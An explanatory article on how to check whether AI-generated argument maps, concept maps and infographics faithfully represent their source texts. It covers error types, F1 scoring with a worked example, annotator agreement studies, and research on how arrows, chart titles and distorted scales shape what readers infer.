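# Checking whether AI-generated diagrams and concept maps faithfully represent source arguments

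## What a diagram of an argument claims, and how it can misstate its source

An argument map is a diagram of reasoning, with claims in boxes and lines showing which claims support or oppose others. Concept maps, causal maps, flowcharts and, more loosely, infographics are related kinds of diagram. Teachers have used such diagrams for years, and a student who draws one of a text has to read the text first. *Concept mapping, mind mapping and argument mapping* (Davies, 2010) describes university staff using mapping software to teach students critical skills, show them how concepts relate, and assess them.

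Language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can now draw a diagram of an uploaded report within minutes. A reader who hasn't opened the report will have trouble noticing if the diagram misstates it. Someone has to compare the two, which is harder than it seems, partly because the same arrow means different things in different kinds of diagram.

The source text is the document that a diagram should represent, and faithfulness is agreement between the two. A node is a labelled box or point, and a link is a line or arrow joining two nodes. The graph consists of only the nodes and links, ignoring layout, colour and size.

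### What a link asserts

The loosest kind of link is the line in a mind map, a diagram that branches out from a central topic. Park (2017) remarks that people drawing a mind map do not think about what the lines mean and only record that two topics go together. A line from "holiday" to "passport" means only that passports have something to do with holidays. Such a line is hard to get wrong, but it conveys very little about what an author argued.

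Concept maps also label their links, so each pair of nodes and the link between them reads as a short sentence, such as "road charge reduces traffic". A checker can look for that statement in the source text.

Each link in an argument map represents an inference. The textbook chapter *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning* distinguishes argument maps, which show logical relations between claims, from mind maps, which show associations between ideas, and concept maps, which show relations between statements and events. A supporting link means that one claim is a reason to accept another, and an opposing link means that it is a reason to reject it. An undercut, which beginners and models may both find awkward, challenges an inference. Suppose someone argues that it rained last night because the pavement is wet, and a neighbour answers that the street cleaners came by at six.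 The neighbour is objecting to the step from the wet pavement to the rain, without denying either, so the objection's arrow has to end on another arrow and not on a box.

A link in a causal map means that one thing influences another. Many causal maps add a plus or minus sign to show whether the influence is positive or negative, and a causal loop diagram is a causal map that shows feedback with arrows that lead back to where they began. Causal links look like the supporting links in an argument map, but they can run in the opposite direction. Wet pavement is evidence of rain, so in an argument map the arrow goes from pavement to rain. Rain causes wet pavement, so in a causal map it goes from rain to pavement. The two relations are easy to confuse in English, since "because" can introduce either a reason or a cause. For *In-Context Learning for Diagram Code Generation* (2026), Logacheva,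 Hellas and colleagues had models make diagrams from teaching texts and gave them separate definitions of the two relations, adapted from a linguists' guide to annotating texts. "Evidence" holds where understanding one passage makes it easier for the reader to accept another, and "cause" holds where one state or event brings about another.

Flowcharts mostly show the order of steps, with a diamond where the path depends on a condition. An arrow in a flowchart need not mean that the earlier step causes the later one or gives a reason for it. Infographics have no settled conventions. They mix short texts, numbers, icons and charts, and an arrow in one may mean "leads to", "is part of" or "read this next". Much of what an infographic conveys comes from size and position, and readers draw conclusions from these that no label states.

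### How a model makes a diagram

Models produce diagrams by two routes. On one of them the model writes text and a separate program does the drawing. The text may be a bare list of links, or it may be code in a small language made for the purpose, such as Mermaid or DOT, the language of the drawing program Graphviz. In DOT a supporting link looks like this:

`"No alternative to driving" -> "Delay the charge" [label="supports"]`

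Graphviz reads such lines and works out where the boxes go. Logacheva and colleagues had models write DOT. In the simplest set-up, the model got the text and short instructions to produce a diagram, avoid crossing lines, keep the nodes uniform and the drawing narrow, and follow flowchart conventions where they apply. In another, a model first broke the text into clauses and named the relation between each pair, such as "evidence", "cause", "condition" or "concession", and a model then drew a diagram from that analysis. The second prompt told the model not to name the relations in the diagram. This may make sense for teaching materials, where students do not need the linguists' vocabulary, but it means the diagram can use identical arrows for relations that the analysis distinguished, such as evidence and cause.

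SVG, a text format for graphics, requires more work from the model, which has to place every shape and word itself. According to Anthropic's *Can Claude produce images?*, Claude builds diagrams from SVG and HTML, the language of web pages, and does not generate illustrations as image tools do.

The other route is to have an image model generate the whole picture, including the lettering and arrows. Google's infographics came about this way. Vorel and Bin Shafqat (2025), in *8 ways to make the most out of Slide Decks in NotebookLM*, report that the feature arrived together with Nano Banana Pro, then Google's latest image model. The model card for a newer one, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, says that the model is still limited in factuality and occasionally confuses left and right. Such a mix-up reverses the argument in a diagram that has "for" on one side and "against" on the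 other.

A diagram's format affects how easily it can be checked. A DOT file lists its links explicitly, so a program can extract them. An SVG file contains the words, but it stores an arrow as a shape with coordinates and may not record which two boxes the arrow joins. *DiagramEval* (Liang and You, 2025), a method for scoring diagrams that models draw for research papers, collects most of the text by scanning the SVG file, but has to show the rendered picture to a second model to identify the connections. With a generated image, the checker has to read the words from the pixels too. A mistake in any of these reading steps can look like an error in the diagram.

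Gemini Notebook shows how ordinary AI-generated diagrams have become. The tool, called NotebookLM until July 2026 (Google, *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*, 2026), answers questions about documents its user uploads. One click turns those documents into a mind map with branches that open and close, according to Google's *Use Mind Maps in Gemini Notebook*, which also asks users to double-check the output. The tool makes infographics too. Google's *Generate an Infographic in NotebookLM* describes three levels of detail, a choice of visual styles from "Professional" to "Kawaii", and a box for instructions such as highlighting three key statistics. It also warns of "visual or factual inaccuracies". Users can download the infographic as an image file, which can then be shared without the source documents.

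The other product is Claude. Anthropic's *Claude now creates interactive charts, diagrams and visualizations* describes diagrams that appear inside a conversation. The feature is on by default, so a diagram may appear without the user asking for one. These visuals change or disappear as the conversation continues, so a checker has no fixed version to examine unless someone saves it.

### Faithful, true, complete, tidy

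Google's *Understand anything with Gemini Notebook* (2026), a sheet for schools, describes the tool as "grounded only in the information you provide". That tells readers where the material comes from, but it doesn't guarantee a faithful diagram, because a model can take every word from the source and still leave out the objection or reverse an arrow. Google's help page also promotes mind maps as a way to find links "that might not be obvious". The author will have made some of those links in passing, but may never have made others.

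Faithfulness is also different from truth. If a source text contains a false claim, a faithful diagram repeats it. If the model corrects the claim without noting the change, the diagram becomes more accurate but less faithful, and a reader can't learn from it what the author actually argued. When Logacheva and colleagues examined diagrams by hand, they recorded factual errors (statements that contradict what is known, or that nobody can verify) separately from departures from the source text.

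They also graded layout separately, deducting marks for flaws such as crossing lines, hidden elements, lopsidedness and excessive width. A grader can count crossing lines without reading the source text, and a diagram with none can still be entirely wrong. The design advice in their prompts covered only layout, and they report giving the models no explicit guidance on faithfulness.

Completeness is harder to judge. Logacheva and colleagues count a diagram as unfaithful if it omits information from the source text or adds information to it. By a literal reading of that definition, nearly every diagram of a long document would be unfaithful, since a diagram is mostly meant to leave things out. A more usable rule is to count an omission as an error when the missing part would have changed a reader's view of the argument. Under this rule, a diagram can usually omit an anecdote, but not an admission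 that the main survey covered only one season. Careful people will sometimes disagree about whether an omission is an error.

### One passage and two maps

Here is an invented passage, with a letter for each claim:

> The city should delay its road charge until it has extended the bus services (A). A survey of one district found that most commuters there have no alternative to driving (B), although the survey covered only the winter (C). Supporters of the charge reply that traffic fell after a neighbouring city introduced one (D), but fuel prices rose that year (E). Above all, the charge would hurt the poorest residents most (F).

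A correct map of this argument has six nodes and five links. B supports A. C weakens B, because commuters who drive in January might cycle in June. D opposes A, because if a charge works next door, there is less reason to wait. F supports A, and the words "above all" mark it as the author's main reason.

E is the undercut. The author accepts that traffic fell in the neighbouring city but suggests that higher fuel prices may have caused the fall, which would make it a weak reason to hurry. A diagram that can join boxes only to other boxes can't represent this well. If E opposes D, the author seems to deny that traffic fell. If E supports A, a past rise in fuel prices becomes a reason to wait for buses, which makes no sense. The mapper has to point E's arrow at the arrow from D to A, or make that step a separate node.

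Suppose a model draws a diagram with three arrows. The first shows B supporting A. The second shows F supporting A, but F sits in a small box in the corner. The third, labeled "causes", runs from "charge" to "less traffic".

| Link | In the passage | In the model's diagram |
|---|---|---|
| B supports A | yes | yes |
| C weakens B | yes | no |
| D opposes A | yes | no |
| E undercuts the step from D to A | yes | no |
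| F supports A | yes, "above all" | yes, in a small corner box |
| Charge causes less traffic | no | yes |

Most of what can go wrong with a diagram of an argument is in that table. The errors have these names:

- Omission: a claim or link that the argument depends on is missing. The counter-reason D and the reply E are both gone, so a reader would not learn that the author had faced an objection.
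- Invention: the diagram contains a claim or link that the source text does not. The author reports that traffic fell after a charge and at once offers another explanation. The arrow turns this into a causal claim, and one that the author disputes. It may well be true that road charges reduce traffic, but that does not make the arrow faithful.
- Wrong direction or wrong type of link: the right two nodes, joined wrongly. If the arrow ran from A to B, the wish to delay the charge would become a reason for believing that commuters must drive. If B opposed A, the survey would count in favour of charging now.
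- Lost caveat: wording that limits a claim has disappeared. A caveat may be a hedge, a condition, an exception or a statement of scope. Here the winter-only survey has lost its limit.
- Changed priority: everything is there, but the emphasis has moved. F has gone from main reason to afterthought.

The categories overlap slightly. The loss of C is both an omission and a lost caveat, but lost caveats deserve their own category because they change the claim that remains. Without C, B looks like a finding about the whole year. One checker might classify the causal arrow as an invention, while another might see it as a garbled version of D and classify it as the wrong type of link. Neither choice alters the scores below.

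### Precision, recall and F1

The usual way to put a number on such a comparison comes from information retrieval, the study of search. A checker sets the generated diagram beside a reference diagram, which a person has made, and counts three things. True positives (TP) are links that appear in both. False positives (FP) appear only in the generated diagram, false negatives (FN) only in the reference. Then

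$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

Precision is the share of the generated links that are correct. Recall is the share of the links that should be there that the diagram contains. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A diagram with the single link "B supports A" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/5. Its F1 is 0.33, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.60.

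The model's diagram of the road charge has two correct links (B and F) and one wrong link, and it is missing three. Its precision is 2/3, its recall is 2/5, and its F1 is 0.50.

The same calculation works for nodes, but the result depends on what counts as a match. The model drew five nodes: A, B, F, "charge" and "less traffic". Under strict matching, three of them match nodes in the correct map, which has six, so the F1 is 0.55. A more generous checker might accept "less traffic" as a version of D ("traffic fell after a neighbouring city brought one in"), which raises the F1 to 0.73. Liang and You count two nodes as matching when the similarity of their texts passes a set threshold, so in any automatic version of this test somebody has chosen how generous the matching is. Generous matching can also hide missing caveats. If the model's box for B reads "most commuters have no alternative to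 driving", without "in one district", it is probably similar enough to pass, and the link from B to A still counts as correct.

The reference map also warrants some suspicion, because trained people do not always draw the same map of the same text. Logacheva and colleagues found no fixed number of ways to draw one concept accurately. A reasonable person might read the winter-only caveat as an objection to the step from B to A rather than to B itself. Scoring the correct map above against that person's map gives four matching links and one unmatched link in each map. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80, even though neither map contains a mistake.

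None of the three numbers reflects the demotion of F. If F were moved from its corner to the middle of the page and set in the largest type, the counts would still be two right, one wrong and three missing, because they come from the graph, which by definition leaves out size and position. The scores also don't reflect which reasons a diagram keeps. If the model had dropped F and drawn D's opposition to A instead, the diagram would have lost the author's main reason and still scored 0.50.

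Giving important links more weight does not catch F's demotion. If F's link counts three times as much as any other, the model's diagram has a recall of 4/7 and a precision of 4/5, and its F1 rises from 0.50 to 0.67. The weighting would lower the score of a diagram that left F out, but it raises this one's because F's link is present, even though it is drawn in a corner. To catch the demotion, a checker has to compare the reason the author ranks first with the reason that gets the most room in the drawing.

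## How far trained people agree when they map the same text

A reference diagram is one person's reading of a text, or at best a reading that several people agreed on after discussion. Anyone who marks a model's map wrong for differing from the reference should know how often a second trained person's map would also differ. Researchers have measured this by having several people map the same texts separately. The results depend partly on the notation, since mappers can only disagree about what it allows them to record.

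### From evidence charts to mapping software

Reed, Walton and Macagno's *Argument diagramming in logic, law and artificial intelligence* traces argument diagrams to the logician Richard Whately, who in 1836 drew a conclusion with its premises branching out below it.

John Henry Wigmore, a lawyer, published the first elaborate notation, a "Chart Method" for trial evidence, in 1913. *Wigmore's Chart Method* (Goodwin, 2000) lists the symbols. A square stands for testimony, a circle for any other claimed fact, and a triangle for an attempt to explain a fact away or a reply to such an attempt. Arrows run upward from evidence to conclusion. In one chart, the prosecution wants to show that a man named Umilian hated the man he allegedly murdered, who had tried to stop his wedding with a false charge of bigamy. A triangle on one side represents the objection that the wedding went ahead, so the grudge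 should have faded. Triangles on the other side represent the reply that the two men still met every day. Wigmore also had marks for how strong each step seemed and how far the chartmaker believed each claim. These marks record the chartmaker's opinion, which may not match any witness's.

The philosopher Monroe Beardsley's 1950 textbook used only numbered circles and arrows, which, as Reed and colleagues point out, offered no way to support or question the step from a reason to a conclusion. Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958) provided one. In one of Toulmin's examples, a man was born in Bermuda, so he is presumably British. The "warrant" for this step is the rule that people born there are British, and the "backing" is the law behind that rule. The "qualifier", here "presumably", gives the strength of the conclusion. The "rebuttal" holds the exceptions that would defeat the conclusion,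 such as both his parents being foreigners. Because Toulmin's scheme has separate places for hedges and exceptions, readers can see when a mapper has chosen to leave either one empty.

Software made maps quicker to draw and added some conventions. Araucaria, a program from the early 2000s, puts premises the mapper has supplied in grey boxes with dashed edges, so readers can tell them from the author's. It also lets the mapper write "probably" on an arrow. The notations researchers have used to measure agreement are simpler. Neither of the two below has a qualifier, so a hedge appears in the map only if it is in the wording of a box.

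### Two collections of mapped texts

*An Annotated Corpus of Argumentative Microtexts* (Peldszus and Stede, 2016) presents 112 short German texts with their argument graphs. The researchers wrote 23 of the texts, and volunteers wrote the rest in response to questions such as whether shopping malls should open on Sundays. The volunteers had to write roughly five segments (clauses or sentences that each make one point), include at least one objection, and leave out anything irrelevant to the argument. The researchers then corrected the language and cut segments that strayed from the issue, so these texts are probably among the easiest to map.

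For each segment, an annotator decides whether it presents the view of the author or an imagined opponent, what function it serves, and what that function applies to. A segment may support a claim, give an example, rebut a claim or undercut a step in the reasoning, alone or together with another segment. Undercuts make up 63 of the 171 attacks. Authors mostly use them to concede an objection and then deny that it matters. Other researchers have since planted errors in these graphs to test whether models can detect them.

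Stab and Gurevych (2016), in *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, used less tidy material, 402 essays that students had posted on a web forum for feedback. Their instructions are 31 pages long. An annotator reads the whole essay, marks its main claim, the claims of the individual paragraphs and the premises, and then links each premise to one claim or one other premise, as support or attack. Links can end only on boxes, not on other links, so the scheme can't express an undercut. Three people annotated 80 of the essays independently and later resolved their differences in meetings. One of them annotated the other 322 alone, so most of the collection, which researchers have also used to test language models, has one person's map as its reference.

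### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement overstates how consistent mappers are. Most pairs of boxes in a map have no link between them, so two people can agree on many pairs just by leaving them unlinked. Suppose a map of an essay has 100 pairs of boxes that could be linked, and two mappers each draw 10 links, 6 of which are the same. They agree on 92 of the 100 pairs, but 86 of those are pairs that neither mapper linked.

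| | Second mapper links the pair | Second mapper does not |
|---|---|---|
| First mapper links the pair | 6 | 4 |
| First mapper does not | 4 | 86 |

They agree on 92 pairs out of 100. But two people who scattered 10 links each at random would be expected to agree on 82, because 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, subtracts this chance agreement and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over it:

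$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}} = \frac{0.92 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.56.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The F1 between these two maps is 0.60, also far below 92 percent. Fleiss's kappa measures the same thing for three or more people, and Krippendorff's alpha is closely related. By a common rule of thumb, a value of 0.8 or more is reliable, and one from 0.67 to 0.8 supports only tentative conclusions.

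On the microtexts, three annotators reached a kappa of 0.83 for the full graph, the figure people tend to quote. According to *Towards segment-based recognition of argumentation structure in short texts* (Peldszus, 2014), the annotators worked on the 23 texts the researchers had made up, and two of the three had written the guidelines.

Agreement on the same texts was much lower in a classroom. In *Ranking the annotators*, Peldszus and Stede (2013) gave 26 undergraduates half an hour with the guidelines and about 45 minutes to map all 23 texts. The students agreed on 44 percent of labels for the full graph, against 8 percent expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.38. Some may not have been trying, since a few chose the first segment as the main claim nearly every time. Agreement among the six students who were best at finding the main claim reached a kappa of 0.69. That is probably a better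 guide to what careful outsiders can do with written instructions, although the researchers selected the six by comparing the students' answers with the researchers' own.

For the essays, Stab and Gurevych report kappas of 0.88 for main claims, 0.83 for premises and 0.64 for the claims in between. For links between boxes in the same paragraph, the kappas are 0.71 for supporting links and 0.74 for attacking links. Their figures conflict on how often a second annotator would draw the same supporting link as the first. The confusion matrix gives 61 percent, but the raw agreement figures imply about 79 percent. The percentage of matching links is roughly the F1 that one annotator would score against another, so a trained person would score between 0.6 and 0.8 on these links. A model that scores 0.7 against one annotator's map may be doing about as well as a second trained annotator would.

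Annotators of other collections also agree more on boxes than on links. *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024) reports an alpha of 0.81 for components and 0.58 for relations. In *Towards Comprehensive Argument Analysis in Education* (2025), a study of Chinese essays, kappa is 0.95 for unit boundaries and 0.68 for the relations between units. The lowest figure that Stab and Gurevych list for earlier work is 0.43, for 24 German scientific articles. People who ask a model for a diagram are more likely to upload something like those articles than a five-sentence text.

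### Why competent mappers differ

Some disagreements arise when annotators divide the text into boxes, before they draw any arrows. One of the essay annotators often left a sentence whole where the others split it. For example, a sentence might say that technology sometimes complicates life but that its convenience matters more. One mapper puts the whole sentence in a single box, while another puts the concession and the claim in separate boxes and draws an attacking link from the concession to the claim. If the first map is scored against the second, it is marked as missing an objection, even though its box includes the objection's full text.

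Mappers also attach the same reason to different targets, especially in paragraphs with several claims or a chain of reasons. To illustrate their scheme, Stab and Gurevych wrote a paragraph arguing that cloning will help people who need organ transplants. They write that cloned organs match the patient because they grow from the patient's own stem cells, that cloning shortens healing, that donors are rare, and that cloning cuts the waiting time. In their map, the rarity of donors and the shorter wait both support the point about healing. A reader could just as well attach them directly to the claim about transplant patients, which arguably makes more sense because a shortage of donors has little to do with how fast anyone heals. This alternative map matches three of the five reference links, for an F1 of 0.60.

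Unstated premises also make agreement harder. Reed and colleagues map an advertisement that tells dieters to drink milk, and they add the premise "You want to lose weight", which the argument needs but the advertisement never states. Someone checking the map strictly against the source text would mark that premise as invented. Trained mappers routinely add such premises, and no rule fixes how many an argument needs.

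Mappers may also disagree about whether reasons work jointly or separately. "All humans are mortal" and "Socrates is human" support "Socrates is mortal" only as a pair, but Socrates' pondering the meaning of life and his dying bravely are separate reasons for calling him great. Real texts are seldom this clear. Wigmore routinely joined all the premises of a step, whereas Stab and Gurevych left the distinction out, partly because theorists still dispute it. Two mappers who read a text the same way can therefore draw different numbers of arrows because they follow different conventions.

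The students in *Ranking the annotators* had the most trouble with undercuts. When one student marked a segment as an opponent's undercut, another chose the same label only 15 percent of the time and called it a rebuttal 47 percent of the time. Peldszus and Stede think the choice between the two often depends on interpretation, and they doubt that annotators will ever agree on it perfectly.

A mismatch with one reference diagram may not be an error, so the checker has to go back to the source text and ask whether a careful reader could defend the link. Using several reference maps and accepting a match with any of them would help, but it would take more work. The essay annotators disagreed much more over whether to draw a link than over what kind it was. When one drew a supporting link, another drew an attacking link between the same boxes less than 1 percent of the time. A model that turns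 a reason into an objection has therefore almost certainly made a mistake.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee that a map is faithful. Some microtext authors mentioned an objection in a passing phrase and dismissed it within the same segment. Under the guidelines Peldszus describes, annotators label such a segment as support. Annotators who follow this rule will all draw the same map, which won't show that the author considered an objection.

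### What readers and students gain

The evidence that maps help people is mixed, which makes all this work harder to justify. In *The evaluation of argument mapping as a learning tool*, Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2010) gave 400 undergraduates ten minutes to study an argument about whether computers can think, presented as either text or a map. Students who read the map remembered more of the argument than those who read the text, but they didn't understand it any better.

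The same researchers followed this up with three experiments. For the first, reported in *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2013), they randomly gave 131 students a text or a map with the same 30 statements. Among students tested in a lecture hall, recall scores averaged 8.0 out of 28 after reading the map and 5.8 after reading the text. The format accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in scores that other measured factors left unexplained. The researchers found no significant difference in comprehension. Students had to judge whether each of 12 statements supported or opposed the main claim, which a map ought to make obvious, yet all groups averaged between 6.5 and 7.5, compared with the 6 expected from guessing.

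In a second experiment, with 286 students and a different topic, maps led to better recall right after reading. When 199 of the students returned a week later, the format no longer had a significant overall effect. Even the immediate advantage may have come partly from the test, which printed statements followed by "Because" or "But" and a blank. The researchers describe argument maps as having words like these on their arrows. The students also studied carefully prepared maps, and they would presumably have remembered an unfaithful map about as well.

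Studies of teaching report larger effects, but their students learn to make maps. *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) pools 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester course. The average gain was about 0.7 standard deviations, and 0.85 in the 15 studies where mapping was the main activity. For comparison, van Gelder cites a gain of 0.11 for a semester of university without such a course and an effect of 0.34 for critical thinking courses in general. TUM Clearinghouse (2023) reports an effect of 0.30 from a later meta-analysis of critical thinking teaching at all ages.

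These comparisons are between different students in different studies. Van Gelder, who helped develop the method, acknowledges that nobody had yet run a large randomised trial, and many of the 26 studies were unpublished. Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2012), in *An evaluation of argument mapping as a method of enhancing critical thinking*, compared an eight-week mapping course with a control group that received no instruction, so the study can't separate the effect of the maps from that of the teaching. Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2011), in *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping*, used a better comparison, dividing 81 students among mapping, outlining and control groups. Van der Brugge (2018), in *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking*, argues that most of the tests used fall short of psychometric standards, and that even the reliable ones may measure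 little beyond intelligence or careful reading.

If the gains are real, they probably come from doing the mapping, which students skip when a model gives them a finished map. Van Gelder notes that mapping a text faithfully is hard even for philosophers, and that students need feedback from skilled instructors, who are scarce.

### Are argument maps worth making?

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* (audio version, Astral Codex Ten Podcast, May 2026), thinks projects to improve debate by mapping it are doomed. His main example is the claim that lockdowns hurt the economy. Even if the claim is true, we can't tell from it whether lockdowns are bad without estimating the size of the harm, comparing it with the benefits and deciding what matters morally. A few circles and arrows hide these steps, and adding more circles makes the map unwieldy. He adds that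 disputes seldom come from a false fact or a named fallacy. People on a panel about AI risk, for example, mostly differed in how much they trusted theoretical arguments. He also doubts that many people want a more laborious way to argue online.

Jamie Joyce, in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, answers that maps are for people outside the argument, such as a council member who has to vote tomorrow. Joyce runs the Society Library, a nonprofit that mapped the debate over Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power plant in California. The map holds 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence. It took about 8,000 hours and was still unfinished when the grant ran out. On this view, a map should contain the many questions that the lockdown claim raises. Joyce grants that apps for settling online quarrels will fail, and that many disagreements are about how to weigh evidence. By its own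 account, the published reply is a version that Claude rewrote in Alexander's voice, so a reader can't be sure which phrases or concessions were Joyce's own.

Much of Alexander's case concerns whether maps can resolve disputes, which a map of a single document doesn't have to do. Joyce's argument about who might use a map is stronger than Alexander's, but the time needed to build and check maps is a serious problem. The Diablo Canyon map took about 80 minutes per item. Joyce says that with AI the Society Library now builds maps ten times as large. At five minutes per item, one person would need nearly 4,900 hours to check a map of that size.

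Alexander's point about weight applies to single documents too. If an author's case rests on how much each reason counts, a map with only "supports" and "attacks" links will leave that out. Joyce's maps have more than twenty kinds of link, including "qualifies" and "makes less probable", which restores some of what Wigmore's and Toulmin's notations could express. But a richer notation also gives mappers more to disagree about. The 26 students reached a kappa of 0.58 when they only had to tell main claims, support and attack apart. When they also had to name the kind of support or attack and its exact target, kappa fell to 0.38.

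## What readers infer from arrows, titles and distorted charts

A diagram can mislead readers even if nothing in it contradicts the source text. Suppose a school reports that grades rose in the year after it banned phones, and that it wants to keep the ban mainly because bullying fell. A model draws an arrow from "phone ban" to "higher grades", adds a box about bullying underneath, and titles the diagram "Phone ban and rising grades". Many readers will probably conclude that the school thinks the ban raised grades and wants to keep it for that reason. Yet the diagram doesn't strictly contradict the report, since the arrow could mean only that grades rose after the ban, the title names two things the report discusses, and the box does mention bullying.

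Someone has to ask readers whether they draw that conclusion, because comparing the diagram's graph with a reference can't show it. Researchers have run experiments that ask readers what they infer for years, but nearly all of these used charts of data.

### What an arrow adds

The best evidence on arrows comes from diagrams of machines. Heiser and Tversky (2006), in *Arrows in Comprehending and Producing Mechanical Diagrams*, gave each of 67 Stanford students a diagram of a car brake, a bicycle pump or a pulley system and asked for a written description. About half the diagrams had arrows showing the order in which the parts work. Coders, who didn't know which version each student had seen, divided the descriptions into small statements and sorted these into structure (the brake fluid is liquid) and function (the fluid travels down the tube). Students who saw arrows wrote more statements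 about function (an average of 2.24, against 1.26 for the others) and fewer about structure (0.52, against 1.65). The differences were about 0.8 and 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment.

In a second experiment, 196 students sketched one of the machines from a written description. Among those who read how the machine worked, 67 percent drew arrows to show motion. Among those who read how its parts fit together, only 16 percent did, even though the structural description of the brake mentioned that the fluid and pistons can move.

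People evidently take an arrow to mean that something happens, but it is less clear whether they take it to mean that one thing causes another. When the coders separated statements about motion from statements about causes, they found no further differences. The students also read the arrows correctly, since the arrows did show a process.

The same habit could lead readers of an argument map to mistake evidence for a cause. If an arrow runs from "many staff are leaving" to "morale is low", they may think the departures lower morale. That is just as believable as low morale causing the departures, but it calls for a different remedy. Labelling the arrow "is evidence that" would probably help, but Heiser and Tversky did not test this, since they compared only diagrams with and without arrows.

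Heiser and Tversky report in *Diagrams and Descriptions in Acquiring Complex Systems* that people find it easier to infer a machine's structure from its function than the other way round. Readers of a diagram without arrows may therefore have trouble working out the missing relations.

### Seeing causes in charts

Readers also infer causes when no arrow is drawn. In *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data*, Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues (2019) generated 100 pairs of numbers with a correlation of 0.6 and gave them four pairs of labels, such as eating breakfast and school grades. Each of 136 crowd workers saw all four topics, each in a different format. They wrote down what they concluded, then rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a causal statement, for example that students would get higher grades if they ate breakfast more often.

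| Format | Mean agreement with the causal statement | Share of written conclusions that were causal |
|---|---|---|
| Bar graph | 76.6 | 34% |
| Text | 71.3 | 39% |
| Line graph | 68.4 | 18% |
| Scatter plot | 67.3 | 21% |

Format had a small effect on the ratings. It accounted for about 3 percent of the variation that other measured factors left unexplained, compared with 27 percent for how plausible the causal link already was. Format had a clearer effect on what people wrote. They drew causal conclusions about twice as often after text as after a line graph. One of the topics was smoking and lung cancer, so agreeing with a causal statement wasn't always a mistake. But all the formats showed the same data, so the evidence can't explain the differences between them.

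Xiong and colleagues wrote their text to match their bar graph, which divided people into two groups and gave an average for each. Readers of the text inferred causation at least as often as readers of the bar graph. So if half the readers of a generated diagram mistake a correlation for a cause, some of them would have made the same mistake with the source text.

A second experiment, with 129 people and variables labelled only X and Y, tested whether the bars or the grouping made the difference. Causal ratings averaged 84.8 when the chart sorted the data into two groups, 83.0 with eight groups and 63.7 with sixteen. The shape of the marks mattered much less, and bars got slightly lower ratings than lines or dots. Xiong and colleagues conclude that summarising data more heavily makes it look more causal. But agreement that X and Y were correlated also fell, from 92.3 with two groups to 69.8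 with sixteen, so people may have seen less causation in the detailed charts because they saw less of a relationship.

In the first experiment, everyone who drew a causal conclusion took the variable on the horizontal axis as the cause, although nothing in the data supported that choice.

Later work fits these results. *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data* (2024) reports that people assume causal links between pairs of concepts before they see any data, and that both these assumptions and the chart shape their judgement. *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* (2024) points out that the illusion appeared with every type of chart, so choosing a different type won't remove it.

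### Titles and what people remember

Kong, Liu and Karahalios (2018), in *Frames and Slants in Titles of Visualizations on Controversial Topics*, showed 104 Americans two charts, each with evidence for both sides of a dispute. One chart showed how many Syrian refugees various countries had accepted, as a total and as a share of the population. The United States ranked third by total and last by share. The other chart showed the US defence budget, which had drifted upward in constant dollars but fallen as a share of the economy. Each title emphasised one side. The refugee chart's title stated either that the United States had accepted more refugees than four other countries combined or that it had accepted a lower percentage than four others.

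When a chart's title supported a policy, such as admitting more refugees, 46 percent of the main messages that people later recalled also supported it, compared with 13 percent when the title opposed it. Of the 101 recalled messages that supported or opposed the policy, 77 matched the title's position. About 80 percent of participants nonetheless judged the information neutral, often because it consisted of statistics. Some gave the title's content as the chart's main message and then said they had forgotten the title.

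The titles had no significant effect on people's own opinions about the policies. This hardly matters for checking faithfulness, since a reader can misunderstand what an author argued without changing their mind about the issue. A bigger limitation is that everyone in this experiment saw a slanted title, so the results show that the two slants led to different memories, but not how much either slant changed what people would have recalled with a neutral title.

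*Trust and Recall of Information across Varying Degrees of Title-Visualization Misalignment* (Kong, Liu and Karahalios, 2019) then tested larger mismatches between charts and their titles. One group of 100 people saw a chart that showed the data supporting the title in pale dots and emphasised the opposite side. Another 100 saw a chart that left out the supporting data. The title lost some of its influence, but in both groups more people recalled its message (34 and 32 percent) than the chart's (14 and 21 percent). The rest mostly recalled just the topic. When the supporting data was missing, people still called the title appropriate in 60 percent of responses.

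Removing the title doesn't help much. Talking Charts' *Frame with care*, a page of design guidelines, reports that several lay readers misunderstood or avoided charts with no clear message attached. Asking for a neutral title doesn't always work either. Kong and colleagues asked people to write neutral titles in a survey before the first experiment, and about 30 percent of the titles favored one side.

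### Distorted scales

People who call a chart misleading usually mean that its scale is wrong. *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations* (Pandey et al., 2015) tested four distorted charts on crowd workers, who were more likely to misread them than undistorted ones. Some distortions exaggerate differences. If the vertical axis of a bar chart starts at 90 instead of 0, the bar for 96 is twice as tall as the bar for 93. If a designer doubles the width of a circle to show a doubled quantity, its area quadruples. Other distortions reverse the message, as when an inverted axis puts higher values lower down and a rise looks like a fall.

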